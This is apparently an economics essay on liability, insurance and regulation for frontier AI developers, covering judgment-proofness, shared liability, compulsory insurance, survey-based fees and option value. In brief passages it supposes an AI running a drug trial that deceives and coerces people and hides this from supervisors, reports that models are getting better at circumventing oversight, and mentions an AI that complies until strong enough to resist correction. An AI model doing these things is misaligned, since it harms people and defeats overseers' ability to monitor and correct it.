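In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks which AI companies would survive a $20 billion liability, roughly the most he thinks insurers could cover for one company. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in AI insurance, though he says it did not fund the research.

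He thought it extremely unlikely that paying $20 billion would bankrupt Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon. Each had net assets and annual revenue in the hundreds of billions and a market value in the low trillions. Smaller developers such as Mistral, then worth about $6 billion, probably could not pay. He was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, because investors might either provide the money or pull out.

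Trout used valuations from early 2025, when Anthropic was worth about $60 billion. Ball's 2026 figure of $800 billion is more than thirteen times as high. At that value, a $20 billion judgment would cost Anthropic's owners 2.5 per cent of their stake, so Trout's doubt about Anthropic now looks out of date.

The answer changes again when the harm is larger. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) gives two examples for scale. Hurricane Katrina did about $125 billion of damage, and by one estimate the COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. The table shows the share of each harm that a company's owners could lose. The $3 trillion company represents the technology giants.

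| Value of the company | $20 billion harm | $125 billion harm | $5 trillion harm | $16 trillion harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 billion (Mistral, early 2025) | 30% | 5% | 0.1% | 0.04% |
| $60 billion (Anthropic, early 2025) | 100% | 48% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| $800 billion (Anthropic, 2026) | 100% | 100% | 16% | 5% |
| $3 trillion | 100% | 100% | 60% | 19% |

The largest developers have enough assets at risk for liability to deter them much as textbooks describe when the potential disaster is the size of Katrina, but none has enough when it is the size of the pandemic.

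These shares measure deterrence, and victims would probably recover less. A young AI company consists largely of algorithms, a brand and skilled employees. Trout points out that algorithms and brands are hard to sell after a bankruptcy, and that California does not enforce contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor. The owners could therefore lose $800 billion while the victims receive only a fraction of that.

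Trout concludes, to his own surprise, that judgment-proofness is not the main thing distorting AI companies' decisions. He gives more weight to the race for market share, safety research that rivals can copy, and overconfident founders. Shavell's model leaves out future profits and motives other than money, and Trout's intuition is that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash. That intuition covers only two men and sums far below the trillions at which the problem is worst. Ball uses a company's market value instead of its present assets, which also answers part of the objection about future profits, because investors count those profits when they price the company.

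The effect also exists outside the model. Trout cites studies of environmental liability, including Judson Boomhower's work on drilling companies, as strong evidence that firms take less care when bankruptcy limits what they can lose. He also mentions a complication that the economist T. Randolph Beard discovered. A company that goes bankrupt would have lost the money it spent on care anyway, so care is slightly cheaper than it looks. This hardly matters for rare disasters. If the chance of disaster is 0.125 per cent, the discount is also about 0.125 per cent.

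### A limit that the state created

Shareholders in an AI company can lose what they invested but generally no more, even if the company ruins thousands of strangers. Statutes create this protection, called limited liability. A bank that objects to it can refuse to lend or ask the owners for a personal guarantee, so between willing parties it works much like a contract term, but the victims of an AI disaster never had the chance to bargain. The US states that grant the protection require little in return, and Shavell noted that Kentucky had abolished even its requirement that a new company start with $1,000.

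The state already intervenes in a market with limited liability. Suppose a company creates a 0.1 per cent chance each year of a $5 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $5 billion a year, but owners with $800 billion at stake face only $0.8 billion of it. Other people bear the remaining $4.2 billion, which works like a subsidy for taking risks. Someone can reasonably accept limited liability and oppose safety rules, but they have to defend that combination by its results, since both are government interventions.

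Limited liability explains only part of the gap, because the owners' wealth is finite too. Trout put Musk's fortune at $374 billion in 2025, about 7 per cent of $5 trillion. He counts that fortune as a reason to think that Musk's company xAI could pay a $20 billion judgment. But Musk would have to volunteer the money unless a court made shareholders answer for their company, which is called "piercing the corporate veil". A technology giant could get the same protection by running its AI work through a subsidiary with few assets. Abolishing limited liability would also make many people afraid to own shares, because one disaster could take their homes.

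Damages that a company cannot pay act as a subsidy, and a defender of that subsidy could say that AI also benefits people who never pay for it. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil responds in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that governments can support useful AI directly with grants, tax credits and prizes, so they need not excuse companies from the harm they cause. Officials may direct grants badly, as Weil acknowledges, but a subsidy that consists of unpaid damages grows with the danger of the project.

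### Shavell's list of remedies

Shavell reviewed the ways of dealing with judgment-proof companies and found a fault in each. Compulsory insurance can make companies less careful if insurers can't observe what they do. A minimum asset requirement shuts out some companies that should be allowed to operate. He imagines a chemical plant that could do several million dollars of harm but, because accidents are rare, has an expected cost of only $100,000. Requiring $2 million in assets would exclude owners who could easily pay the $100,000. Piercing the corporate veil helps only if the shareholders have money and can control the company.

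Safety regulation is only as good as the regulator's rules. It also lets too many companies enter a dangerous business, because those that obey the rules don't pay for the harm that still occurs. Fear of prison doesn't depend on a company's assets, so it can deter when damages can't, but criminal punishment is expensive.

Despite these faults, Shavell suggested that a combination of remedies would probably be best, but he did not work one out. He also left aside the cost of administering the remedies, which Demsetz would have asked about.

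### Damages for near misses

Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages, a payment beyond the victims' losses, when an AI system causes harm that its developer can afford to compensate, but in a way that suggests the system could easily have caused a catastrophe. The developer would then pay for the risk it took, even though the catastrophe didn't happen.

In his example, an AI system running a drug trial can't find enough volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 participants, causing $100,000 of harm to each and $10 million in total. The jury also finds that using this system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk was $2 billion, so each participant receives another $20 million.

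American law is an obstacle to Weil's remedy of punitive damages. Courts award them only for malice or recklessness, which the participants in the drug trial would find hard to prove, and courts hesitate to approve awards many times larger than the actual harm. In the drug trial, the ratio of punitive damages to actual harm is 200 to 1. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil traces limits on this ratio to the due process clause of the US Constitution. A legislature could drop the requirement of malice, but an ordinary statute can't remove a constitutional limit. This is a fair objection by Demsetz's standard, because it concerns whether Weil's remedy could exist at all.

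The complaint that juries can't estimate the chance of a catastrophe is weaker, because it compares juries with a perfect estimator. Weil replies that a regulator has to make the same estimate to decide how strict to be, and has to do so before anything has gone wrong, while a jury has seen how the system failed. He also told AXRP that juries' estimates can be inaccurate as long as they aren't consistently too high or too low, since companies respond to the award they expect.

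But this second reply holds only if the company can pay even the highest awards. Suppose the right award is $2 billion, and juries are equally likely to award $0.5 billion or $3.5 billion, so they are right on average. A company worth $2 billion would pay $0.5 billion half the time and $2 billion the other half, for an average of $1.25 billion, so random errors would make it too careless.

A more serious difficulty is that the scheme needs near misses. Weil acknowledges, in both the essay and a shorter post, *The limits of liability* (2024), that it would fail for dangers that give no such warning. It would also work poorly if warnings were uncommon. The $2 billion award covers the whole risk only if every company that takes the risk ends up in court. If one in ten did, the award would have to be $20 billion to have the same effect, and many developers could not pay that. Developers might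 also learn to prevent small, embarrassing failures without making a catastrophe much less likely. To address this, Weil would raise the damages when preventing the small harm would also have helped to prevent the large one.

Regulation has an advantage here because an agency can demand tests or block a release before anybody is hurt. But the agency may not recognise a danger that has given no warning.

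Weil lists other gaps in liability. It does little to fund safety research that everyone can use, and it only weakly constrains governments and foreign developers with no assets in the country. Courts also won't assign liability when the chain of cause and effect is too long. If Meta published a model that helped Chinese companies catch up, and OpenAI rushed out something harmful in response, no court would hold Meta responsible. Weil would fill such gaps with subsidies, treaties and some direct regulation.

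Weil's essay responds to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who want liability to play a supporting role until regulators are ready. He expects some of the regulators' rules to be too strict and others too lax, and argues that strict liability, "properly applied", would discourage innovation only when its risks exceed its benefits. He is therefore comparing agencies as they are with courts as they might be after a difficult reform. He acknowledges the obstacles to that reform, but they also belong in the comparison.

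### Making rivals pay the rest

Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes that the other frontier developers pay whatever the responsible company cannot. Each would contribute according to its riskiness, which a formula would estimate from the computing power it uses, the size of its models and its AI revenue. He borrows the idea from the funds through which American insurers cover a failed insurer's customers.

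In Ball's example, the responsible company would lose its $800 billion and its rivals would owe $4.2 trillion. A rival with a tenth of the industry's estimated risk would owe $420 billion, which might bankrupt it too. The responsible company's incentive doesn't change, because it still can't lose more than $800 billion. But the measure that cuts the chance of disaster by 0.1 percentage points, worth $0.8 billion to that company, is now worth another $4.2 billion to its rivals, provided they can pay. They therefore have a reason to want the measure adopted, and might press the careless company to adopt it.

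Friedman expects the rivals to share safety tools, agree on audits and perhaps insure one another, as many large American law firms do. Such cooperation depends on how much they can learn about each other, and developers have commercial reasons to keep their methods secret. He would also exempt safety agreements from competition law if necessary, which could help established companies keep newcomers out. His formula would do little to reward care because computing power, model size and revenue measure how big a developer is. A company could reduce its share more easily by shrinking than by training its models more safely.

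The obvious objection is moral hazard, since a company may take more risks if its competitors will pay for them. Friedman answers that companies already take risks at other people's expense, but the public currently pays. This answer succeeds if the responsible company must spend everything it has before its rivals pay anything. The objection then works only against an ideal in which every company pays in full. But Friedman also considers letting rivals pay earlier, to rescue a company whose survival would benefit everyone. That company would have less to lose than it does today, so its incentive to take care would be weaker than under ordinary liability. Friedman suggests making it repay the money over time, which would restore some of the incentive.

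His scheme also needs courts to find companies liable. If courts rarely do, he notes, the rivals have little to fear.

### Testing before release

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) models what happens when a government combines liability with compulsory testing. In the model, a developer decides how novel to make an algorithm. A more novel algorithm is more useful, but its harm to the public is more uncertain. The developer can release it to everyone at once or try it first on a small group, which reveals how harmful it is.

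If the developer has to pay for all the harm, it makes the same choices as an ideal planner. If it can't pay more than its revenue, it tests too little and chooses the wrong level of novelty. But once a test has revealed the harm, even limited liability leads to the right decision about a full release.

If an algorithm would bring in $10 billion in sales but was certain to do $50 billion of harm, its developer would have to hand over all its revenue and would gain nothing from releasing it. If there were instead a 1 per cent chance of $5 trillion of harm, the expected harm would still be $50 billion, but the developer would expect to pay only $100 million (1 per cent of its $10 billion in revenue), so it would release the algorithm. Limited liability weakens deterrence when the harm is uncertain, and in this model a test removes the uncertainty.

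Guerreiro and colleagues therefore find that compulsory testing with limited liability comes close to the ideal. It briefly delays algorithms that are safe enough to release immediately. Requiring official approval without liability does worse, because developers still choose designs that are too risky.

The result depends heavily on what a test can reveal. A trial with a few thousand users may show that a chatbot gives bad medical advice, but it is much less likely to show whether one user in ten million could build a weapon with it.

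A later version, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), drops the assumption of a perfect test and reaches a different conclusion. In its model, some uncertainty remains after the test, and developers are more optimistic than the rest of society. Liability no longer works well, even for companies that could pay, because a developer who thinks a disaster is impossible doesn't expect to pay for one. Limited liability adds to the problem, since the harm is still uncertain when the developer decides on a full release. The best policy in this model is for a regulator to limit the size of the trial and then approve or forbid the release. The model also takes the algorithm as given, so the earlier objection that under official approval developers would choose designs that are too novel doesn't apply.

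The regulator in this model wants only to maximise social welfare and knows how large the trial should be. The economists mention in their conclusion that powerful companies may capture a real regulator, but their proof leaves this out. Anyone who used the proof alone to recommend a real agency would be comparing imperfect developers with an ideal state, as Demsetz accused Arrow of doing.

Guerreiro and colleagues are more cautious about actual policy. They expect liability to work well where developers know much more than regulators, both broadly agree about the danger, and courts can enforce the damages. Testing and approval become more attractive as disagreement grows and damages get harder to prove or collect. No court could collect $5 trillion from a company worth $800 billion, so for the largest harms the case for approval depends mainly on how often a real regulator would forbid a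 useful model or allow a dangerous one.

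## What insurers will not cover, and whether that proves a failure

A company that cannot pay for a disaster could in principle insure against it. The insurer would then have its own money at stake, which would give it a reason to check the company's precautions and charge more for carelessness. But insurers sell AI developers far less cover than a disaster would require. Advocates of regulation call this gap a market failure. Demsetz denied that a gap in insurance proves a market failure, so the reason for this one matters.

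### What makes a risk insurable

Insurers do best with many similar, independent risks. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 houses, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down in any year, and a fire costs $300,000. The insurer can expect about ten fires a year and $3 million in claims. The chance of more than 20 fires is about 1 in 600, so $6 million is enough for almost any year. A premium of $300 per house covers the average claims. If investors want an extra 5 per cent a year for putting the $6 million at risk, that adds $30 to each premium.

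Now suppose the insurer covers 10,000 businesses that all use the same AI model, with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a flaw in the model costs each of them $300,000. The average loss per customer is still $300. But all the claims would arrive together, so the insurer needs $3 billion to pay them, and the investors' 5 per cent comes to $15,000 per customer. Insurers can lower this cost by using the same money to back unrelated risks such as hurricanes, but the cover would still cost many times the average loss. In a 2025 news report, *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber risk at the insurance broker Aon, said insurers can't afford a mistake by an AI provider that becomes "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

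A single loss can be too large to insure even if it isn't correlated with others. A house fire costs little compared with the insurer's capital, and insurers pass part of any larger risk to reinsurers, which insure insurance companies. But the $5 trillion attack in Ball's example would exceed the combined capital of all insurers and reinsurers.

An insurer also needs some idea of how likely a loss is. Fire insurers can estimate this from long records, but there are none for AI-assisted epidemics. Insurers sometimes cover risks despite this problem, and Trout examines how they have priced nuclear accidents, terrorism, pandemics and cyberattacks. But uncertainty makes cover more expensive. If estimates of a disaster's yearly probability range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the expected yearly cost of a $20 billion policy ranges from $200,000 to $20 million.

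AI models also change faster than most things people insure. A policy that begins with one model may end with a much more capable one, so a year without accidents is weak evidence about the next year. Anthropic warned investors in October 2026 that its models may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures, as Mills reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026). Anthropic added that models are getting better at circumventing oversight and are therefore harder to monitor. This makes moral hazard harder to limit, because insurers do so by monitoring their customers, and an AI company may not know what its own model is doing.

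### How much cover there is

Trout puts the surplus of all US property and casualty insurers, meaning their assets minus what they owe, at about $1.1 trillion. That is 22 per cent of $5 trillion, and the same money also backs policies on cars, homes and businesses across the country. His ceiling of about $20 billion for any one AI company is 0.4 per cent of $5 trillion.

Trout's $20 billion ceiling is an estimate of what insurers might be able to provide, and developers have bought far less. News reports in 2025 put OpenAI's cover for AI risks at about $300 million, or 1.5 per cent of that ceiling. *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* cites one person familiar with the policy who said the true figure was much lower. All the article's sources agreed that the cover fell far short of what a series of multibillion-dollar legal claims could cost.

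Insurers have also been removing AI from ordinary business policies. In the United States, they generally need a state commissioner's permission to change what a policy covers. By April 2026, commissioners had approved more than 80 per cent of requests to exclude AI-related damage, according to reporting cited in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) by CSIS, a Washington think tank. CSIS calls this "regulating by withdrawal". The figure counts requests, so it can't be used to tell how many businesses have lost cover. The approvals show that the state helped create the gap in cover, although insurers might have raised their prices or left if commissioners had refused.

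CSIS argues that many American businesses effectively cannot do what they cannot insure. If so, insurers' retreat from AI risks may lead a hospital that would have to bear the loss itself to give up an AI tool worth using, which is the kind of excessive caution that worried Arrow. But a frontier developer whose investors accept the risk can carry on without cover, and no insurer then checks its precautions.

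In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its public share offering, filed on 26 October, Anthropic says that a single insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Anthropic also says that its present policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", as quoted in Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026).

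Companies have reason to list every danger they can think of in a prospectus, because shareholders may sue over any they omit. Anthropic's list runs to more than 90 pages, and a warning that something "may" happen is weak evidence of how likely it is. Still, the company was trying to sell shares and had no obvious reason to invent a shortage of insurance. The shortage also affects losses far smaller than a catastrophe. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that insurance did not fully pay for the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and that Anthropic has given unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover other people's losses.

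### When going without cover makes sense

By Demsetz's reasoning, the businesses that share an AI model may do best without insurance that costs more than it is worth to them. Each can pay $15,300 a year or face a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $300,000. Most companies that could survive the loss would sensibly keep the risk, and the lack of policies would not be a sign of inefficiency.

The same reasoning applies to much of what developers leave uninsured. Anthropic and its owners bore whatever part of the copyright settlement the insurers did not pay. Investors can spread such losses by holding shares in many companies, often more cheaply than an insurer could. The claims also arose from the company's own choices about training data, and full insurance would have given it less reason to choose carefully.

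Demsetz's answer weakens when the loss would fall on strangers, because they don't decide whether to buy the policy. Liability insurance against a catastrophe benefits a developer's owners, whose company it protects, and the victims, who get paid. But the owners make the decision, and they can't lose more than the company is worth. Suppose a policy costs $50 million a year to provide and the owners value it at $10 million. The public values it at $200 million, partly for the compensation and partly because the insurer would insist on precautions. The owners will not buy the policy, even though they and the public together would gain $160 million a year from it.

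A follower of Demsetz could reply that the public is free to pay for the policy, and that if organising millions of people would cost more than $160 million, they are better off without it. That is right, but a law requiring the developer to buy the policy might achieve the same result for less, because the public would not have to organise. People can also insure their own homes and lives, but those policies give the developer no reason to take care.

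Advocates of regulation should be equally cautious about treating insurers' withdrawal from AI coverage as evidence that AI is dangerous. An insurer cannot promise to pay $5 trillion for a disaster, whether the yearly chance of it is one in a hundred or one in a million. At one in a million, the expected loss is $5 million a year, which the benefits of a useful technology could easily outweigh.

The problem with the market is therefore that developers have only a weak incentive to take care. The lack of insurance matters mainly because insurance might have strengthened that incentive. Whether it would have depends on how the available kinds of insurance would work.

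### Paying people in advance

Ordinary insurance is useless against human extinction because nobody would be left to claim, so an insurer could sell the cover for almost nothing. Under a proposal called apocalypse insurance, developers would instead pay everyone they endanger in advance, as the price of being allowed to run the risk. A developer that could not afford this would have to stop or make its work safer. The idea is meant to appeal to libertarians, because it treats people's safety as something they own and a developer must buy.

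The price rises quickly with the danger. Suppose training a model carries a one in a million chance of killing everyone, and people would accept an average of $1 each to run that risk. The developer would owe the world's 8 billion people $8 billion. At a chance of one in a thousand, the same rate gives $8 trillion, ten times Anthropic's value in Ball's example. Most people would probably demand more than a thousand times the money to accept a thousand times the risk of death.

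This scheme has serious practical faults. Somebody must estimate the risk without any record of past extinctions, and every developer will dispute the estimate. If each person may refuse the money, a single refusal stops the project. If people may not refuse, some authority has to set one price for everybody, collect the money, deliver it to 8 billion people and close companies that don't pay. Private courts and agencies might do this instead of a state, but they would need so much power that public choice theory would apply to them too. An authority that charges for harms nobody has yet seen could also exaggerate them to raise money or to punish companies it dislikes.

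The proposal is more useful as a benchmark, a role Demsetz allowed for ideals. It describes what developers would pay if they had to obtain consent, and real arrangements can fall short of that to different degrees.

### A compulsory insurer owned by its customers

Trout wants insurers to act as private regulators. They can inspect a company, set conditions, charge more for carelessness, pay for safety research or refuse cover. These efforts reduce harm only if they outweigh the moral hazard that the cover creates. Trout expects little benefit where products hurt the people who buy them, because customers already punish companies for that. He sees more potential for insurers to reduce harm from rare catastrophes that hurt outsiders.

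Trout therefore recommends a narrow mandate that would require a few leading developers to insure against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. The law would encourage a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. It would ban pure captives, which are insurers owned by the one company they cover, because a developer could use one to insure itself with no outsider checking its work. He also finds that insurance works best when the law makes one party, here the developer, liable without proof of fault.

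A sole insurer would not have to relax its standards to keep customers from going to a competitor. Members of a mutual would also pay for one another's disasters, which gives them a reason to object to a careless member. But the members would be commercial rivals with secrets to protect. They might agree on rules that all of them find easy to meet, or on rules that keep newcomers out. A pool of five developers would also spread risk much less than a pool of 10,000 houses, so one disaster could use up everything the members had paid in.

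The mandate would also do little about the largest harms. The safety measure that cuts the chance of Ball's $5 trillion attack by 0.1 percentage points is worth $5 billion to society but only $800 million to the developer's owners. An insurer that covers the company for $20 billion would save $20 million in expected claims (0.001 × $20 billion). If the insurer passed all of that on through a lower premium, the company would gain $820 million from the measure, still less than a sixth of society's gain. Insurance of this size would help far more with a $6 billion developer that might cause a $20 billion disaster, because the premium could reflect the entire harm.

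This damages Trout's argument less than it seems to, because he thinks a shortage of assets explains only part of developers' carelessness. Insurers might still correct founders' overconfidence or pay for safety research that no developer would fund alone. Those benefits depend on insurers' knowledge and judgement, which sceptics doubt.

Trout reports the sceptics' evidence fairly. Insurers have underpriced risks to win customers and failed to coordinate with one another, and some have encouraged customers to tick boxes or hide information. In a 2025 paper he cites, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff draw on cybersecurity to argue that liability and insurance can do only a limited amount for AI safety. Cyber insurance is a good comparison because it also covers a technology that changes quickly, attackers adapt to each new defence, and one flaw in common software can produce thousands of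 claims. An insurer that can't tell which precautions work can't reward them, and may settle for ones that are easy to list on a form.

Trout's single insurer would not be tempted to underprice, but it would not know any more about which precautions work. It might learn faster, since it would have inside information on every leading developer. Nobody has tried this, so the disagreement is hard to resolve by argument alone. Cyber insurance is discouraging but not decisive evidence.

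Trout's comparison also falls short of Demsetz's standard because he compares insurance with liability alone. He acknowledges that he cannot offer an in-depth comparison with licensing or direct supervision. Even if the mandate is better than liability alone, it could be worse than regulation by a competent agency, or better than regulation by an incompetent one. The state would also have to decide who must insure, against what and for how much.

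### The nuclear precedent

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because private insurers would not fully cover a serious reactor accident. Operators had to buy as much insurance as private insurers offered, which was then $60 million. The government promised up to $500 million more, and the Act capped liability at the total. Congress later replaced most of the government's promise with a pool that every reactor operator must pay into after a large accident. Friedman proposes a similar arrangement for AI companies.

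The government charged nuclear operators for its promise, but Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, calls the pricing crude. Officials set each plant's fee by multiplying its maximum power output by a fixed amount, so two plants of the same power paid the same fee however carefully they were run. The fee could therefore influence safety only through the size of the plant. Operators had other reasons to take care, including a regulator that could withdraw their licence. The crude fees were a missed opportunity to encourage safer operation, but they do not prove that the whole arrangement made nuclear plants less safe.

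The state would still act as an insurer if such schemes were abolished. As Trout points out, a government can't credibly promise to abandon disaster victims or let a vital industry collapse. Companies know this, so they may take more risks. The government is then insuring them for free, and charging them a crude fee may be better than charging nothing.

### Fees set by a survey

Trout proposes a compulsory programme in which the US government would charge AI developers a risk-based fee for each large training run and, in return, indemnify them against catastrophes. If experts put the chance of a $5 trillion disaster at 0.1 per cent, the developer would owe $5 billion. A precaution that halved the chance would save the developer $2.5 billion, which is what the precaution is worth to society. As long as the developer could afford the fee, its own assets would no longer limit its incentive to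 take care.

The government knows less than the developers about their models, so Trout would survey independent experts and the developers themselves. To encourage honest answers he would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert gives an answer and also predicts how others will answer. The method then pays more for answers that turn out to be surprisingly common. An answer's score is

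log(actual share of experts who give it ÷ share that the experts predicted)

Suppose 30 per cent of the experts say the risk is above 0.1 per cent, when the group had predicted that 20 per cent would. With natural logarithms, that answer scores log(0.30 ÷ 0.20), or about 0.41. The opposite answer, which 70 per cent gave and the group had predicted from 80 per cent, scores about –0.13. People who hold an opinion tend to think it is more common than other people do. Each expert can therefore expect their true opinion to be more common than the group predicted, so they can expect a better score from answering honestly, as long as most of the others are honest.

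Developers want low fees, so they have a reason to lie about the risk. Trout suggests paying more for good answers, fining collusion heavily, making independent experts a large majority of respondents, and leaving each developer's answers out of the calculation of its own fee. He notes that this last measure gives each developer a reason to push up its rivals' fees. That would break up a conspiracy to understate the risk, but it rewards developers for exaggerating the risk instead of reporting it accurately.

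Experts could answer honestly and still be wrong. The method measures what they believe, so if they all overlook the same danger, they will score well and the fee will be too low. In the example, a true risk of 1 per cent would call for a fee of $50 billion instead of $5 billion. Experts on AI catastrophes also can't learn from outcomes the way weather forecasters learn from the next day's weather. Trout asks for more tests of the method.

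Trout's scheme could also repeat the fault he found in the nuclear fees. His sample survey question is how likely a disaster is from a model trained with a given amount of computing power. If the survey covers only that, a developer can lower its fee only by training a smaller model, just as a nuclear operator could lower its fee only by building a smaller plant. To avoid this, the survey's experts would need to judge each company's precautions, but most experts work outside the companies and can't see those precautions. Trout would run the survey about once a year, so a developer that improved its safety between surveys would have to wait for a lower fee.

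Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research, using a formula that favours projects with several backers. The government adds up the square roots of the contributions to a project, squares the result, and tops up the project's funding to that amount. If four developers each give $1 million, the project receives (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. If one developer gives $4 million, the project receives $4 million and the government adds nothing. This rewards research that helps the whole industry, but a company could exploit it by posing as several contributors, and Trout accepts that officials would have to police such fraud.

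Officials would choose the experts, write the questions, decide how much computing power brings a developer into the programme and put a value on each disaster. A developer facing a $5 billion fee would have a strong reason to lobby them. The survey limits political judgement but does not remove it, so officials' incentives deserve the same scrutiny in this scheme as in any other agency.

### When the government cannot pay either

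A government can pay for far larger disasters than insurers can, because it can tax and borrow. A cost of $5 trillion comes to about $15,000 for each of some 340 million Americans. This is an advantage when a disaster ruins some people and spares others. The advantage shrinks as the damage spreads, because the taxpayers are then also the victims, and it disappears if nobody survives. Trout concedes in a footnote that governments "are also judgment-proof" in the face of existential risks.

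For harms short of extinction, missing insurance seems to be a stronger argument for state control as the possible harm grows, because private insurers stop offering cover and only the government still can. But neither could compensate people for their own extinction, so a critic who faults the market for failing to provide that cover is comparing it with something no institution could offer.

Only the fee in Trout's scheme still works, because the developer pays it before the disaster. He accepts that one could see it as a Pigouvian tax, which charges people for the harm they impose on others. The fee might lead a developer to take more care, or to abandon a training run that was not worth the risk. Payments under apocalypse insurance could have the same effect. So could an agency that ordered a dangerous project to stop or, where the law required cover, a mutual that refused to insure it.

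Insurers' refusal to cover extinction is therefore not enough reason to prefer government handling of that risk. Only prevention could justify that preference. The government would have to be better than the private alternatives at recognising dangerous projects and changing or stopping them in time, without blocking so many safe ones that its intervention does more harm than the risk.

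## What changes when a mistake cannot be undone

Preventing a disaster requires someone to foresee it, and defenders of markets doubt that officials can. The libertarian writer Adam Thierer argues for "permissionless innovation" in AI. As Winter and Bullock describe it, the government would only enforce existing laws and help the industry agree on voluntary standards. The usual case for such a policy relies on trial and error. Companies try many things, customers and courts punish those that do harm, and other companies copy what works, so nobody has to know in advance which ideas are good.

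Some past attempts to regulate early support this view. Winter and Bullock contrast the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which personal computers soon made mostly obsolete, with the government's more successful hands-off treatment of the early internet. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, point out that the 2021 first draft of the European Union's AI Act ran to over 100 pages without using the term "large language model". ChatGPT, which is built on one, appeared the next year. Bryan and Teodoridis would restrict developers in advance only to prevent specific, foreseeable harms.

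Trial and error works if people survive the error, find its cause and can still change course. When a self-driving car misreads a junction, someone may die, but the company can correct every other car. After an engineered epidemic, or the loss of control over a powerful AI system, the survivors might be unable to recover, and if humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to learn from the mistake.

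A good safety record is also weak evidence about rare disasters. Suppose a technology is either safe or has a 1 per cent chance each year of ending civilisation, and people start out thinking the two equally likely. The dangerous version would have an 82 per cent chance of getting through twenty years without disaster. After those twenty years, people should still put the chance that the technology is dangerous at 45 per cent.

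Broughel generally favors letting AI risks emerge and then dealing with them, but he concedes that this may not work for existential risks. Even so, he presumes that "there will be early signs of problems before an AI apocalypse occurs". Early signs are plausible for AI-assisted hacking, where weaker tools do less damage first. They are less plausible for an AI system that follows instructions until it is powerful enough to resist correction, because until then it would look safe.

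### The value of waiting

Kenneth Arrow, whose paper on invention Demsetz had attacked, later helped work out when it is better to postpone an irreversible decision. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered land that someone could develop now or later but could never restore. Leaving the land undeveloped has extra value because the owner can use any information that arrives in the meantime. This extra value is called quasi-option value, or option value for short.

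Suppose a technology yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. There is a 10 per cent chance that it is harmful, in which case it also does 60 worth of damage in every period that people use it. Its net benefit averages 4 per period (10 − 0.1 × 60). After the first period, everyone finds out whether it is harmful.

If people can stop using it, adopting it now is worth 4 in the first period. In the second period, they have a 90 per cent chance of gaining 10 and otherwise stop, which is worth 9 and brings the total to 13. Waiting gives up the first period and is worth 9. If people cannot stop, adopting now is worth only 4 + 4 = 8, so waiting is better. But if they also learn nothing by waiting, they have to adopt blindly in the second period, which is worth only 4, so adopting now is better.

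| | Adopt now | Wait one period |
|---|---|---|
| People can stop, and learn by waiting | 13 | 9 |
| People cannot stop, but learn by waiting | 8 | 9 |
| People cannot stop, and learn nothing by waiting | 8 | 4 |

Having the information raises the value of waiting by 5, but waiting gives up 4, the average gain from the missed period. Small changes can reverse the result. If the chance of harm were below one in eleven, adopting now would be better even though nobody could stop using the technology later. If waiting would expose a harmful technology only with probability q, it is worth 4 + 5q, which exceeds the value of adopting now, 8, only when q is above 80 per cent.

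If the harmful version caused a loss of 600 per period instead of 60, adopting the technology now would result in an average loss of 100. People who learned nothing by waiting should then never adopt it, so the absence of new information would be a reason to keep a ban rather than lift it.

*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) quotes Arrow and Fisher as writing that an action's being irreversible does not mean that it "should not be undertaken". Irreversibility lowers the action's benefits, which one then weighs against the costs as usual.

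### How fast to adopt

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to a whole economy. Each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may be disastrous. If the disaster comes, some industries will be unable to switch back. Every year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, so it is best to start with the industries where the damage would be smallest and add others as confidence grows.

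In their illustration, there is a 20 per cent chance that a disaster lies ahead, and if it does, it would arrive after 20 years on average. Half of the industries using the technology could not give it up, and the damage in each would be one to five times its output. By their formula, after 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one lies ahead falls to about 8 per cent. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it improves 1.8 points faster.

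Acemoglu and Lensman argue that a better technology should spread more slowly. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Rapid growth also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a few years' delay at the start matters less. When the damage is small compared with what the technology produces, however, faster improvement favours faster adoption.

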